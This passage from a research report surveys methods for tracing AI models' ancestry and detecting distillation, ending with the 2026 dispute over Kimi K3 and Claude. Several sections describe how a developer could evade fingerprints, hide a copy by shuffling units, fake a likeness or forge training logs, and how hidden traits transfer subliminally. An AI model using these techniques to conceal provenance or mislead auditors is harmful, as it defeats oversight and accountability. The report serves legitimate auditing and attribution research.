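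A standard algorithm turns these scores into a family tree. The tree was exactly right for five descendants of Mistral 7B whose makers had published their history. With prompts about code instead of mathematics, the algorithm got the branches right but misplaced the root. When the researchers expanded the set to 111 open and 45 closed models, most of them grouped by family.

However, the tree mixed together models from the OPT, Pythia and Falcon families, although different organisations had trained them. Yax and colleagues note that OPT, Pythia and the Falcon model closest to OPT were all trained on versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The algorithm groups similar models whether the similarity comes from shared weights or shared training text, so neighbouring models need not have a common ancestor. It also puts every model at the tip of a branch, even ancestors of other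 models in the tree, such as Mistral 7B.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, compared the meaning of whole replies. They gave 305 models the same 600 prompts, turned each reply into an embedding, then joined each model's embeddings and compressed the result into a short signature. They then trained a classifier to tell 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face documents as related from 83 random pairs. On held-out pairs, it had 90% precision, 96% recall and an AUC of 0.98. A classifier based on PhyloLM's scores had an AUC of 0.79.

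Each test set contained only about 33 pairs. Random pairs are also fairly easy to reject, because most combine models from different developers. An investigator will more often have to judge two models that are alike for a reason other than shared history. Prompts made of random words worked at least as well as real questions, which suggests that the signatures do not depend on what models know.

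Signatures can also suggest where to look for better evidence. Microsoft says in its documentation that it fine-tuned Orca 2 from Llama, but does not give the version. Orca 2's signature lay among those of Llama's chat models, and Wu and colleagues consider these its likely starting point.

### Recognising a known model

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTDNA*, tried to identify exact models among 115, including several Pythia models that differ only in their random seed. They found that changing the sampling settings can alter a model's replies as much as replacing the model does. Their distance measure is 0 when two models' replies have the same distribution and 1 when the distributions do not overlap. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 moved a model's replies by 0.975 on average, more than the average distance of 0.943 between two models of the same family. Lowering it to 0.7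 moved them by 0.992, about the same as the distance between models from different families.

Hu and colleagues collected reference replies from each known model at eight settings, because users of a commercial service often do not know its settings. To identify an unknown model, they sent it 20 prompts four times each and looked for the closest set of reference replies. This method picked the right model 81% of the time, compared with 74% for LLM DNA's signatures and less than 1% for guessing. Training a classifier on the reference replies raised the figure to 90%. In a separate test on 86 commercial chat services, the closest match was right 87% of the time.

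The method was much less accurate when several known models behaved alike. It was right 41% of the time in the fifth of cases where the rival models were most similar.

In all these tests, the correct model was among the candidates. Hu and colleagues also tested models outside the candidate set. They set a distance limit meant to accept about 95% of known models, but it also accepted 83.5% of unknown ones, wrongly matching each to a known model. A classifier trained to reject unknown models reduced this to 52%. An accuser who compares a suspect with public models will therefore often find a convincing match even if the suspect came from a private model that only its developer can test.

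### Detecting distillation

A student model learns to give replies to which its teacher assigns high probability. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) uses this tendency in DistillTrace, a test for models that handle both images and text. The teacher's owner asks the suspect model 200 questions and calculates the probability *p* that the teacher assigns to each token of the answers. Each token's score is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 if *p* is 0.5 and about 2.2 if *p* is 0.9.

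The owner averages these scores over each answer, then subtracts the average score that the teacher gives to four unrelated models' answers to the same question. Without this step, easy questions would make every model look like a student, because the teacher would assign high probability to almost any model's answers. The owner then uses a standard statistical test to check whether the differences are positive more often, and by larger amounts, than expected by chance.

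The researchers who tested DistillTrace made 64 student models by training four small models on the replies of four teachers to four sets of questions, in every combination. DistillTrace had an AUC of 0.85 and detected 33% of the students at a 1% false positive rate. Seven existing methods, four of which inspect a model's internals, did no better than chance, because they measure general resemblance between two models and a student mostly still resembles the model it started as.

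Detection fell to 12% when the suspected model had different hidden instructions and to 10% when it used different sampling settings. The test questions must also resemble those in the distillation data, which the teacher model's owner may not know without access logs.

### When related models are rare

Researchers often test their methods on collections where related pairs are common, but in a real search most pairs are unrelated. The 305 models in LLM DNA form 46,360 pairs, and Hugging Face documents only 83 of those pairs as related.

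LLM DNA's precision of 90% was measured on roughly equal numbers of related and unrelated pairs. Together with its recall of 96%, this implies that it flags about 11% of unrelated pairs. Suppose an investigator searches 10,000 pairs, 100 of them related, once with LLM DNA and once with Stemma at the threshold that flags 1% of unrelated pairs.

| Method | Related pairs flagged, out of 100 | Unrelated pairs flagged, out of 9,900 | Share of flagged pairs that are related |
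|---|---|---|---|
| LLM DNA | 96 | 1,076 | 8% |
| Stemma | 88 | 99 | 47% |

A positive result multiplies the odds that two models are related by about 9 with LLM DNA and by about 88 with Stemma, whatever the odds were beforehand. If the probability of a relationship was already 50% based on other evidence, a positive result would raise it to about 90% with LLM DNA or about 99% with Stemma.

A positive result from DistillTrace at its strict threshold multiplies the odds of distillation by about 33, enough to raise a 1% probability to 25%. A negative result is much weaker evidence because the test misses two students in three. It lowers a 50% probability only to about 40%.

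### Hiding a likeness

Most of these tests assume that nobody is trying to defeat them. Nikolić and colleagues evaluated theirs against developers who did not know about it, and note that someone who did could alter a model's replies to make it less like its parent. Zhang and colleagues allow for a developer who knows how Stemma works in general but does not know the questions or adapt the model to them. Because their questions came mostly from one public exam set, they suggest investigators use several sets or write private ones.

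In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested whether a company hosting a copied model could evade detection. They examined ten fingerprinting schemes, in which an owner recognises a model by patterns in its replies to secret questions. Some of these patterns occur naturally, and others are planted. The host could make at least 94% of the checks fail for nine of the schemes, and 65% for the tenth, while keeping the model useful to ordinary customers.

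The ten schemes did not include Stemma, PhyloLM or the test by Nikolić and colleagues, so it is unclear how well those three would hold up against a similar attempt. But someone who has copied a model has a strong reason to hide it, so when a test is used to look for copying, a negative result is much weaker evidence of innocence than the published recall figures suggest.

### Faking a likeness

A provider may also want its model to resemble another. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) shows that a provider can adapt a weak model so that fingerprint tests identify it as a stronger one, and would then be able to charge for the stronger model. A test designed to catch accidental differences between models may therefore fail when the provider is dishonest.

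Imitating another model's particular mistakes seems to be harder, at least through instructions alone. In a one-day experiment in 2026, an independent researcher tested GPT-5.4 on 105 multiple-choice maths questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. GPT-5.4 normally chose the same wrong option as GPT-4o on 24 of them, and on 52 when the researcher told it to predict GPT-4o's likely errors and answer accordingly.

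When the researcher changed only the name of the model that GPT-5.4 was told to imitate, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer on 197 of 211 questions that the two named models had answered differently. It was apparently imitating a weaker model in general rather than the named one. An instruction to imitate a particular model is therefore unlikely to explain odd errors that two models share. The experiment did not test training on another model's replies, which could pass on that model's specific mistakes.

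### False accusations

In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023), Liu, Zhang and colleagues showed that an accuser can also be dishonest. They studied schemes for image classifiers, which label the contents of pictures. In these schemes, an owner registers a set of test images with the unusual labels the owner's model gives them. If a suspect model gives enough of the same labels, a judge concludes that it came from the owner's model.

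An image altered slightly to make one model mislabel it often fools separately trained models too. A dishonest accuser can fill the test set with such images and then claim to own models that have no connection to the accuser's. Liu and colleagues succeeded against every scheme they tried, and also made a false ownership claim against Amazon's commercial image recognition service.

Registering the test in advance protects against some false claims based on planted marks, but it did not stop accusers who chose images that would also fool future models. They could register these images before the suspect model existed. Requiring more matching labels would make false claims harder, but it would also leave more copied models undetected.

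A judge could expose many false claims of this kind by running the accuser's test on models known to be unrelated, since it would probably identify them as related too. These control models therefore protect against fraud as well as coincidence, provided that the accuser does not choose them. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes similar false claims and proposes a type of fingerprint designed to resist them.

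Zhang and colleagues warn that someone could misuse Stemma to support a false claim, and that nobody should rely on it alone to attribute a model or enforce a licence. Hu and colleagues write of DistDNA that claims about copied weights, common training data or shared ancestry "require evidence beyond response similarity". Before such a claim has serious consequences, they want supporting documents or evidence from the weights, a calibrated estimate of the uncertainty, and a way for the accused to contest the finding.

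## What weights and activations can and cannot show

Someone who has two models' weights can look for traces that never appear in the models' replies. These traces can show very clearly that one model inherited weights from another. They are much less useful for detecting distillation or identifying the text a model learned from. Even with complete access, people can still disagree about how a model works.

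### Testing for independent starting points

Zhu and colleagues test the null hypothesis that two models had independent random initialisations. Their test relies on the fact that a layer's hidden units are interchangeable before training. In a layer of 10,000 units with random weights, unit 1 is as likely as unit 7,000 to end up responding to dates. Training gives each unit a role, and fine-tuning mostly leaves those roles in place, so a derived model keeps its parent's order. The orders of two separately initialised models should match only by chance, even if the models were trained on the same text.

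Suppose an investigator shuffles the units in one model, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it. Standard training methods treat all units alike, so training from initial weights shuffled in the same way would have produced exactly this shuffled model. In symbols, *A*(π(θ<sub>0</sub>)) = π(*A*(θ<sub>0</sub>)), where *A* is the training process, θ<sub>0</sub> the initial weights and π the reordering. Every order of the initial weights was equally likely, so training was as likely to produce the shuffled copy as the real model. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable.

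The investigator can therefore calculate an exact p-value without training anything:

1. Measure how similar the first model's weights are to the second's.
2. Make *T* shuffled copies of the first model and measure the similarity of each to the second.
3. Count the copies that are at least as similar as the real model, add one, and divide by *T* + 1.

With 99 copies, the p-value can't be lower than 0.01. A faster version pairs each unit in the first model with a similar unit in the second, choosing the pairs that give the best match overall. If the models are independent, every pairing is equally likely. Even with ten units, there are about 3.6 million possible pairings, so the chance that each unit would match the one in its own position is about 0.0000003. The test calculates the correlation between the paired positions and combines the results from all the layers, so it doesn't need a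 perfect match.

Like the training-order test, this one needs no control models. It also requires no assumptions about how the second model was made, so the first model's developer doesn't have to trust the other developer's account.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. The 69 related pairs all had negligible p-values. The p-values for Llama 2 and four of its descendants were below 10<sup>−307</sup>, too small for the computer to represent. One of the four, a mathematics model called Llemma, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. Comparing outputs worked much less well. Llama 2's next-token probabilities differed more from those of its descendant CodeLlama than from those of the original Llama, which started from separate random weights.

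The researchers also trained two OLMo models on the same data, with different initialisations and a different data order. The exact tests showed no sign of a relationship, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.93 at four points in training. The test can therefore distinguish shared weights from shared training text, which was the hardest distinction to draw from replies.

### Disguised copies and reused parts

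Someone who has copied a model can defeat this test by shuffling the model's hidden units, which doesn't change its replies. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for this case. In many recent language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up", and multiplies their results together. The researchers conjecture that a shuffle must move both sets together to leave the replies unchanged.

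The investigator runs the same text through both models and pairs their units twice, once by their gate activations and once by their up activations. If one model is a copy of the other with its units shuffled, both pairings recover the same shuffle. If the models are unrelated, the two pairings should agree only by chance.

Nobody has proved that this test gives exact p-values. But its results for the 141 independent pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values for independent models should be, and its results for all the related pairs were again close to zero. The researchers then retrained each of the 32 feed-forward layers of Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, from scratch, one at a time. The test still detected the relationship to Llama 2 every time, even in the retrained layer. The researchers did not replace all the layers at once.

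The second test can also find reused parts. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which of the larger model's 32 layers the smaller model's 28 came from. It also suggested which 8,192 of the 14,336 units in a layer Meta had kept, and these were scattered throughout the layer. StripedHyena-Nous-7B has a different design from Mistral-7B, but a comparison of their weights showed that they probably share an embedding layer and some attention weights.

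A low p-value does not show which model came first or whether both derive from a third, so an investigator needs dated files or other records to find out.

### Refusal directions

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, identify a model's family from the way its activations change when it receives a harmful request. They give the model a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activations at the last token of each, and average them within each set. If *h* and *s* are the averages for the harmful and harmless prompts at one layer, the refusal direction there is:

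*r* = (*h* − *s*) / |*h* − *s*|

Dividing by the length of the difference leaves only its direction. The fingerprint is the average of these directions over the middle layers. Xu and Sheng compare two fingerprints using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

The fingerprint matched all 76 popular derived models tested, from six families, to the right family. Compressing a model's weights to fewer digits left its similarity to its parent at 0.97 or above, while merging it with another model reduced the similarity to between 0.67 and 0.79. The similarity fell to about 0.5 for two models whose safety training had been deliberately broken. Eight independently trained models had an average similarity to one another of less than 0.01, ignoring the sign.

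The perfect score is less impressive because the right family was always among the six candidates, and because two older methods that also inspect a model's internals scored 100% on a set of 48 derived models. Xu and Sheng suggest rejecting any match below 0.2, which would have excluded all the unrelated models they tested. But a descendant of Llama 3.1 8B with many of its weights pruned scored only about 0.3 against its relatives, so heavier pruning might push a derived model below 0.2.

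The near-zero scores also don't show that independent models refuse in different ways. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01, positive or negative. Models with separate initialisations number their internal dimensions in unrelated ways, so their refusal directions would look random relative to each other even if both models refused by the same procedure. The fingerprint probably works because derived models inherit their parent's numbering. If so, someone who copied a model could hide the relationship by renumbering the dimensions consistently throughout the copy, without changing its replies.

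### Why distilled models escape

Zhu and colleagues count a student model and its teacher as independent if they were initialised separately, so a high p-value from their test is not evidence against distillation.

Xu and Sheng's study includes a model that DeepSeek made by training Llama 3.1 8B on replies from R1. The model's refusal direction had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.63 with those of four other Llama descendants. This correctly points to Llama as the source of its weights but gives no evidence about R1, the source of the replies. To detect distillation by examining the weights, an investigator would have to look for something that the teacher's replies put there.

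### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a teacher model's preference from data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. This happened mainly when the teacher and student started from the same base model, so it may be possible to test for a common origin by training a suspect model and observing how it changes.

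Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design and repeat it with open models. They tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never sees the instruction about cats. They then ask the student each of 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is, 100 times and count how often its answers mention cats.

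Nief and colleagues fine-tune the student with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction made by multiplying two thin tables of numbers. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights has a million entries, but a correction of rank 8 needs only 16,000 numbers. A higher rank allows a more complicated correction.

The effect depended strongly on the rank. For wolves, the student Qwen2.5-7B mentioned the animal in 8.9% of answers before training. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the figure was 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt:

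| System prompt during training | System prompt during testing | Answers mentioning wolves (rank 32) |
|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | The same | 50.4% |
| "You are Qwen…" | None | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | The same | 95.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 0.7% |

The preference was therefore almost undetectable unless the student received the same prompt again. For cats and eagles, most of the effect remained when the researchers applied the correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt.

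*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for why the base model matters. Telling a model to love an animal shifts its activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student trained on those numbers can predict them better by making the same shift, which also gives it the preference. Across ten traits, applying the shift to the model that produced the numbers improved its predictions of them more reliably than applying a second model's own version of the shift improved that model's predictions. Traits that were hard to induce by shifting activations, such as a love of raccoons or frogs, did not transfer.

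To use this as a test, an investigator would give the possible parent a trait, have it generate numbers, fine-tune the suspect on those numbers and check whether the trait appeared. Suppose, using invented figures, that the trait transferred in 60% of attempts between models with the same base and 5% of attempts between unrelated models. A transfer would then multiply the odds of a shared base by 12, raising a 1% probability to about 11%, and a failure would reduce the odds by a little more than half.

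The measured figures vary too much between models for anyone to use the test this way yet. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect, but it was much larger in Qwen than in Gemma and essentially absent in Ministral. Nief and colleagues did not find it in Llama 3.1 either. If a model can't acquire traits even from a copy of itself, its failure to acquire one from a suspected parent is not evidence that the two are unrelated. The investigator should therefore first check that the suspected parent can pass the trait to a copy of itself.

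A positive result is also open to doubt, because some traits transfer between model families. The post *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports transferring positive attitudes towards Catholicism, New York City and Stalin through normal-looking text. Such text gives a student more to learn from than numbers do, so a test should use numbers and include unrelated models as controls. The test might also measure many traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examined 30 traits and found that related ones transferred in consistent clusters, although the transfer of any single trait varied a lot. Nobody has shown that these clusters can identify a model's parent.

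For anyone who has the suspect model's weights, the tests by Zhu and colleagues are a better choice than a test based on subliminal learning, because they take less compute and are far more decisive. A subliminal learning test would be most useful when a company lets customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. OpenAI does this, and Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. But OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning procedure, so an outsider could not choose the rank or tell whether the procedure caused a negative result.

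### Comparing internal representations

Checking whether two models work alike requires a different comparison of their activations than tracing their weights does. For example, two tiny models might have two units each. In the first, the activations are (1, 0) for "cat", (0.8, 0.6) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "lorry". The second has the same units in the opposite order, so its activations are (0, 1) for "cat", (0.6, 0.8) for "dog" and (1, 0) for "lorry".

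The two models differ only in how they number their units, but comparing their activations for "cat" position by position gives a cosine similarity of 0. Within each model, "cat" has a similarity of 0.8 with "dog" and 0 with "lorry". Comparing these internal similarities would correctly show that the models arrange the three words identically.

Researchers can allow for differences in how models number their units in several ways. Zhu and colleagues pair units that respond alike to the same text. Huh and colleagues compare which items lie close together in each model. Another approach is to look for a single mathematical map that converts one model's activations into the other's. The more differences a method ignores, the more often independent models will look similar under it. Ignoring numbering makes a method better for comparing how models work, but it discards the evidence that makes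 inherited weights so easy to recognise.

Even a close match does not show that both models use the matching activations to produce their answers. Changing the activations provides better evidence. Nief and colleagues took activations from a student model that had acquired a preference for an animal and copied them into the original model, which lacked the preference. The original model then began to show it. Copying worked at many positions in the text but not at the last token before the answer, which suggests that attention had to process the signal first. The two models shared a base, so their units corresponded. With unrelated models, the researchers would first have needed a map between the two sets of activations, and a failure could have resulted from an inaccurate map.

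### Many explanations of one network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe the algorithm that a network's weights carry out. If each network had one correct description, an investigator could compare two systems by comparing their descriptions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the field's usual standards pick out a single description.

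Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute this from simpler steps in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the other way round.

One common strategy is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then work out what each neuron in it does. One study tested every possible circuit in a network and found 85 that worked perfectly. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logical steps in about 536 ways on average, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total.

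The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry out its steps. Researchers test a proposed match by replacing the activations that supposedly represent an intermediate result with those from a different input, then checking whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 ways of locating them in the network that passed every such test, including at least one for each algorithm.

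As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation under this strategy, and fewer than 2% did under the other. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so it puts few constraints on an explanation. A language model handles vastly more inputs, which might rule out most candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

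A better objection is that the standards for an explanation were too weak. A circuit that works after researchers remove the rest of the network may not be what the intact network relies on. Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They also consider the view that an explanation need only predict and control a network's behaviour, in which case several explanations can be equally good.

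Finding the same algorithm in two systems is weak evidence that they work alike if many other algorithms would also fit each system. Finding different algorithms is equally weak evidence that they work differently, because the researchers may have stopped searching after finding a different one in each. They should at least search both systems for the same list of algorithms. They can also compare how the systems respond to changes in their weights, as in the experiment with the two skull-drawing networks. This doesn't require them to agree first on an explanation of either system.

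### Forging a training record

Neither a model's weights nor a detailed log of its training may be enough to show which data it learned from. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that training on different datasets can produce the same weights. The paper considers companies that have to delete a person's data and prove that a model no longer depends on it.

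The argument is clearly right in the simplest case. If the same sentence appears on two websites, a model trained on one copy will have exactly the same weights as a model trained on the other, so nobody could tell from the weights which website the developer used.

Training on different data can produce the same weights. Developers train on small batches of examples. At each step, the training software calculates how each example in the batch would change the weights, then applies the average change. Suppose a model has only one weight, and the two examples in a batch would raise it by 2 and 4. The average is 3, so the weight rises by 3. Two other examples that would raise it by 1 and 5 have the same average. Nobody could tell which pair the developer had used by looking only at the weight before and after the step.

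A training log lists the batch used at each step and the weights saved after it. An auditor checks the log by repeating each step from the previous saved weights and confirming that the result is within a small distance, ε, of the next saved weights, which allows for rounding. A developer can forge the log by keeping the saved weights and replacing any incriminating batch with one that produces nearly the same change in the weights. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* forges logs in this way.

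Thudi and colleagues prove that such replacements exist for any tolerance above zero, if the batches are large enough. The average of a large batch is close to the average for all the data, so two large batches will produce similar changes. If *b* is the number of examples in a batch and σ² is the variance of the change produced by a single example, the probability that a batch's change is ε or more away from the overall average is at most:

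σ² / (*b*ε²)

With σ² = 1, lowering this limit to 1% takes a million examples per batch for a tolerance of 0.01, and 10<sup>14</sup> for a tolerance of 10<sup>−6</sup>. A forger can do better by trying many batches and keeping the best, but the proof does not show that forgery is practical at a strict tolerance. The proof also assumes that both datasets are random samples from the same source, so it does not show that a developer could pass off a model trained on a competitor's chatbot replies as one trained on encyclopaedia articles.

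Thudi and colleagues also forged training steps for LeNet5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They looked for batches that left out one chosen image but made nearly the same change to the weights. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) later measured how much the results differ when a step is repeated without forgery on the same kind of network. The results can differ because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total.

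| Repeated step | Typical distance from the recorded weights |
|---|---|
| Honest, on the same model of processor | 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| Honest, on a different model of processor | 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Honest, on a different model, with the order of additions fixed on each | 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| Forged, with batches of 1,000 images | 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| Forged, using only 1,000 of the 60,000 images | Below 10<sup>−4</sup> |

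An auditor with the original type of processor could therefore detect even the better forgeries, but with a different type might miss them, or set the tolerance too low and reject an honest log. Honest repetitions matched exactly on the original hardware and software when the order of additions was fixed, so in that case the auditor could require a distance of zero.

Suliman and colleagues found a wider gap when they tried existing forging methods on four kinds of network throughout training. When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the largest honest ones. With bfloat16, a faster but less precise number format, they were still about 100 times larger. Replacing one example in a large batch was sometimes much easier, and with bfloat16 the error could be as small as an honest one. This worked best for examples the model already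 predicted well, since they hardly changed the weights. But a forger has to replace the example every time it appears, including early in training, when it usually has a larger effect.

*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) reached the opposite conclusion from Thudi and colleagues because it required an exact match. It gives conditions under which no other set of training examples could have produced a saved set of weights. Every set of weights sampled in the study met those conditions, including some that the earlier method would have classed as forgeable. The study also found that small errors grow during training until the final models are clearly different.

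This last finding greatly limits what forging shows. A forged log passes because the auditor restarts each step from the genuine saved weights, which stops the errors from accumulating. A model trained on the forged batches from the beginning would probably end up with different weights. According to Suliman and colleagues, nobody yet knows whether anyone can construct a second, honest-looking course of training that passes through different weights and ends at the same model.

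Exact forgeries may exist outside the original dataset. Suliman and colleagues proved that exact forgeries are impossible for simple, fully connected networks trained on one example at a time, but that larger batches can have infinitely many. They altered 32 images of digits so that a network with eight hidden units would change by almost exactly the same amount as it would with the original images, but the altered images needed pixel values that ordinary image files can't contain. They suspect that finding valid images would take an impractical amount of computing. Text might be similarly difficult, since a forger can't use a fraction of a token.

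*The Measure of Deception* (2025) estimates how quickly the volume of possible forgeries shrinks as the tolerance, ε, gets stricter. For linear regression and one-layer networks, the volume shrinks in proportion to ε, so a tolerance ten times stricter leaves about a tenth of the volume.

Forging therefore weakens training logs most when a developer wants to deny using a few particular documents. It is much less of a threat when the accusation concerns millions of a competitor's replies, because the forger would have to replace whole batches repeatedly. If the forger tried 100 candidate batches for each step, forging every step would take about 100 times as much computing as the original training. But checking the whole log takes about as much computing as training the model, so an auditor of a large model may only be able to check a sample of steps. Developers also often train large models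 in bfloat16, where forgeries are hardest to detect. Registering a hash of each batch before its step would stop a developer from choosing replacements later, as would a practical training proof.

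## The dispute over Kimi K3 and Claude in 2026

In July 2026, American officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building its model Kimi K3 by distilling Claude. Outsiders could query both models, but Anthropic keeps Claude's weights secret, so nobody outside the company could compare them with K3's. The public argument was therefore about K3's replies and American companies' claims about their account records.

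### The accusations

Anthropic made its first accusation, described earlier, on 23 February. It attributed 16 million exchanges to three Chinese laboratories, including over 3.4 million to Moonshot that targeted skills such as coding, data analysis and the use of software tools.

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (Willison, 2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 mostly beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but lost to the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

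Within days, people were sharing a screenshot in which K3 introduced itself as Claude. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, he cited information held by the US government and described an internal Moonshot platform that switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection.

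Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance. It told a Chinese newspaper that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models.

In August, researchers reported that K3's outputs were close to the hidden reasoning of American models, but said they could not establish that distillation was the cause.

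Three American security agencies warned about distillation in September. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The same month, Anthropic attributed over 23 million further exchanges between May and July to Moonshot and alleged that Moonshot had answered some of its own customers with Claude's replies. On 30 September, OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

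Later reports concern newer models. In October, The Information said that Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train Kimi K3.1 Pro. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that this claim came largely from anonymous sources and that similar outputs alone would not establish it. Most recently, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Moonshot had begun distilling these models because OpenAI and Anthropic had blocked its access to theirs.

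### K3's claims to be Claude

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked K3 about its identity many times, and it called itself Claude in about 15% of replies. As a control, he put the same questions to a Qwen model and a GPT model, and neither claimed to be Claude in 48 replies (Berczi and Kim, *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, 2026). That makes a true rate above about 6% unlikely for either model, so K3's rate was unusual.

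The 15% figure depends on how often the test used each phrasing of the question. Most of K3's claims to be Claude came in response to one phrasing, so a test that used it more often would have produced a higher rate. Berczi and Kim ran their own test on 17 July, with no system prompt, and K3 claimed to be Claude in four of ten replies. The 95% confidence interval for that result is about 17% to 69%.

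A model can learn the wrong name without distillation, as early assistants did from text about ChatGPT. According to *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, the name a model gave began to depend on context as text about other chatbots accumulated. That would explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6, as mentioned earlier, named DeepSeek as its developer when asked in Chinese. If K3 learned to call itself Claude in this way, the explanation is shared training text.

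*Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* compares the two explanations more directly. After fine-tuning on answers written by GPT-4o, the base model OLMo-3-32B identified as a GPT model 70.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on answers written by people, it still did so 45.5% of the time. A single claim to be GPT would therefore raise the odds that this model had learned from GPT-4o's answers, rather than people's, by a factor of only about 1.5.

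The ratio for Claude may well be higher, since fewer models call themselves Claude. None of the other six models that Berczi and Kim tested gave another model's name when they had no system prompt. *Some models don't identify with their official name* found that more than a third of models did so at least once, but each model received 56 requests, and a model that gave another's name once counted the same as one that did so 20 times. If a third of models trained on Claude's replies would call themselves Claude as often as K3 did, and one in 20 other models would, K3's claims would multiply the odds that it was trained on Claude's replies by about seven. Nobody has measured these rates, and K3's claims would be weak evidence if the second were much higher.

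When Greenblatt wrote the opening words of K3's reply himself and let the model continue, it also produced identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which name a version of Claude and its date. Programmers use these identifiers to choose a model when they send requests to Anthropic, but Claude never gives them when asked what it is. This difference between K3 and Claude may be better evidence of a connection than most of their similarities. Claude's chat replies alone would not explain the identifiers, but K3 could easily have learned them if Moonshot trained it on saved records of requests to Claude, each labelled with the version that answered.

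The identifiers also appear in public code and documentation, so K3 may have learned them there rather than from Claude's outputs. A useful control would test whether K3 is as likely to continue text with the dated identifiers of other companies' models. If Claude's were much more likely, even after adjusting for how often each appears in public code, distillation would become a more likely explanation.

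Other findings by Greenblatt suggest that Claude was not the only influence. K3's way of describing its values resembled Claude's, but its hidden reasoning read more like that of OpenAI's models. When K3 reasoned about which developer it should avoid naming as its own, it mentioned OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic. Developers commonly train their models not to call themselves ChatGPT, because so many models have done so. Berczi and Kim note that a model may accept the name Claude and reject ChatGPT only because its developer tried to correct the second mistake and not the first.

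### The claims stop

When Berczi and Kim asked K3 again on 20 July, it called itself Kimi in all ten replies to the direct question. It never claimed to be Claude in 40 replies across four conditions. On the direct question alone, the drop in claims to be Claude from four in ten to none in ten could be chance. If the rate had not changed, all four claims would fall in the first ten of the 20 replies about 4% of the time. Chance is less likely given that there were no such claims in the larger set of 40.

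Berczi and Kim suspect that Moonshot changed something in the service. It could have added a hidden instruction, filtered the replies or retrained the model. None of these changes would alter how K3 originally learned the name, so the disappearance is not evidence against distillation. It is hardly evidence for distillation either, because any company would want to stop its new model from introducing itself as a competitor's.

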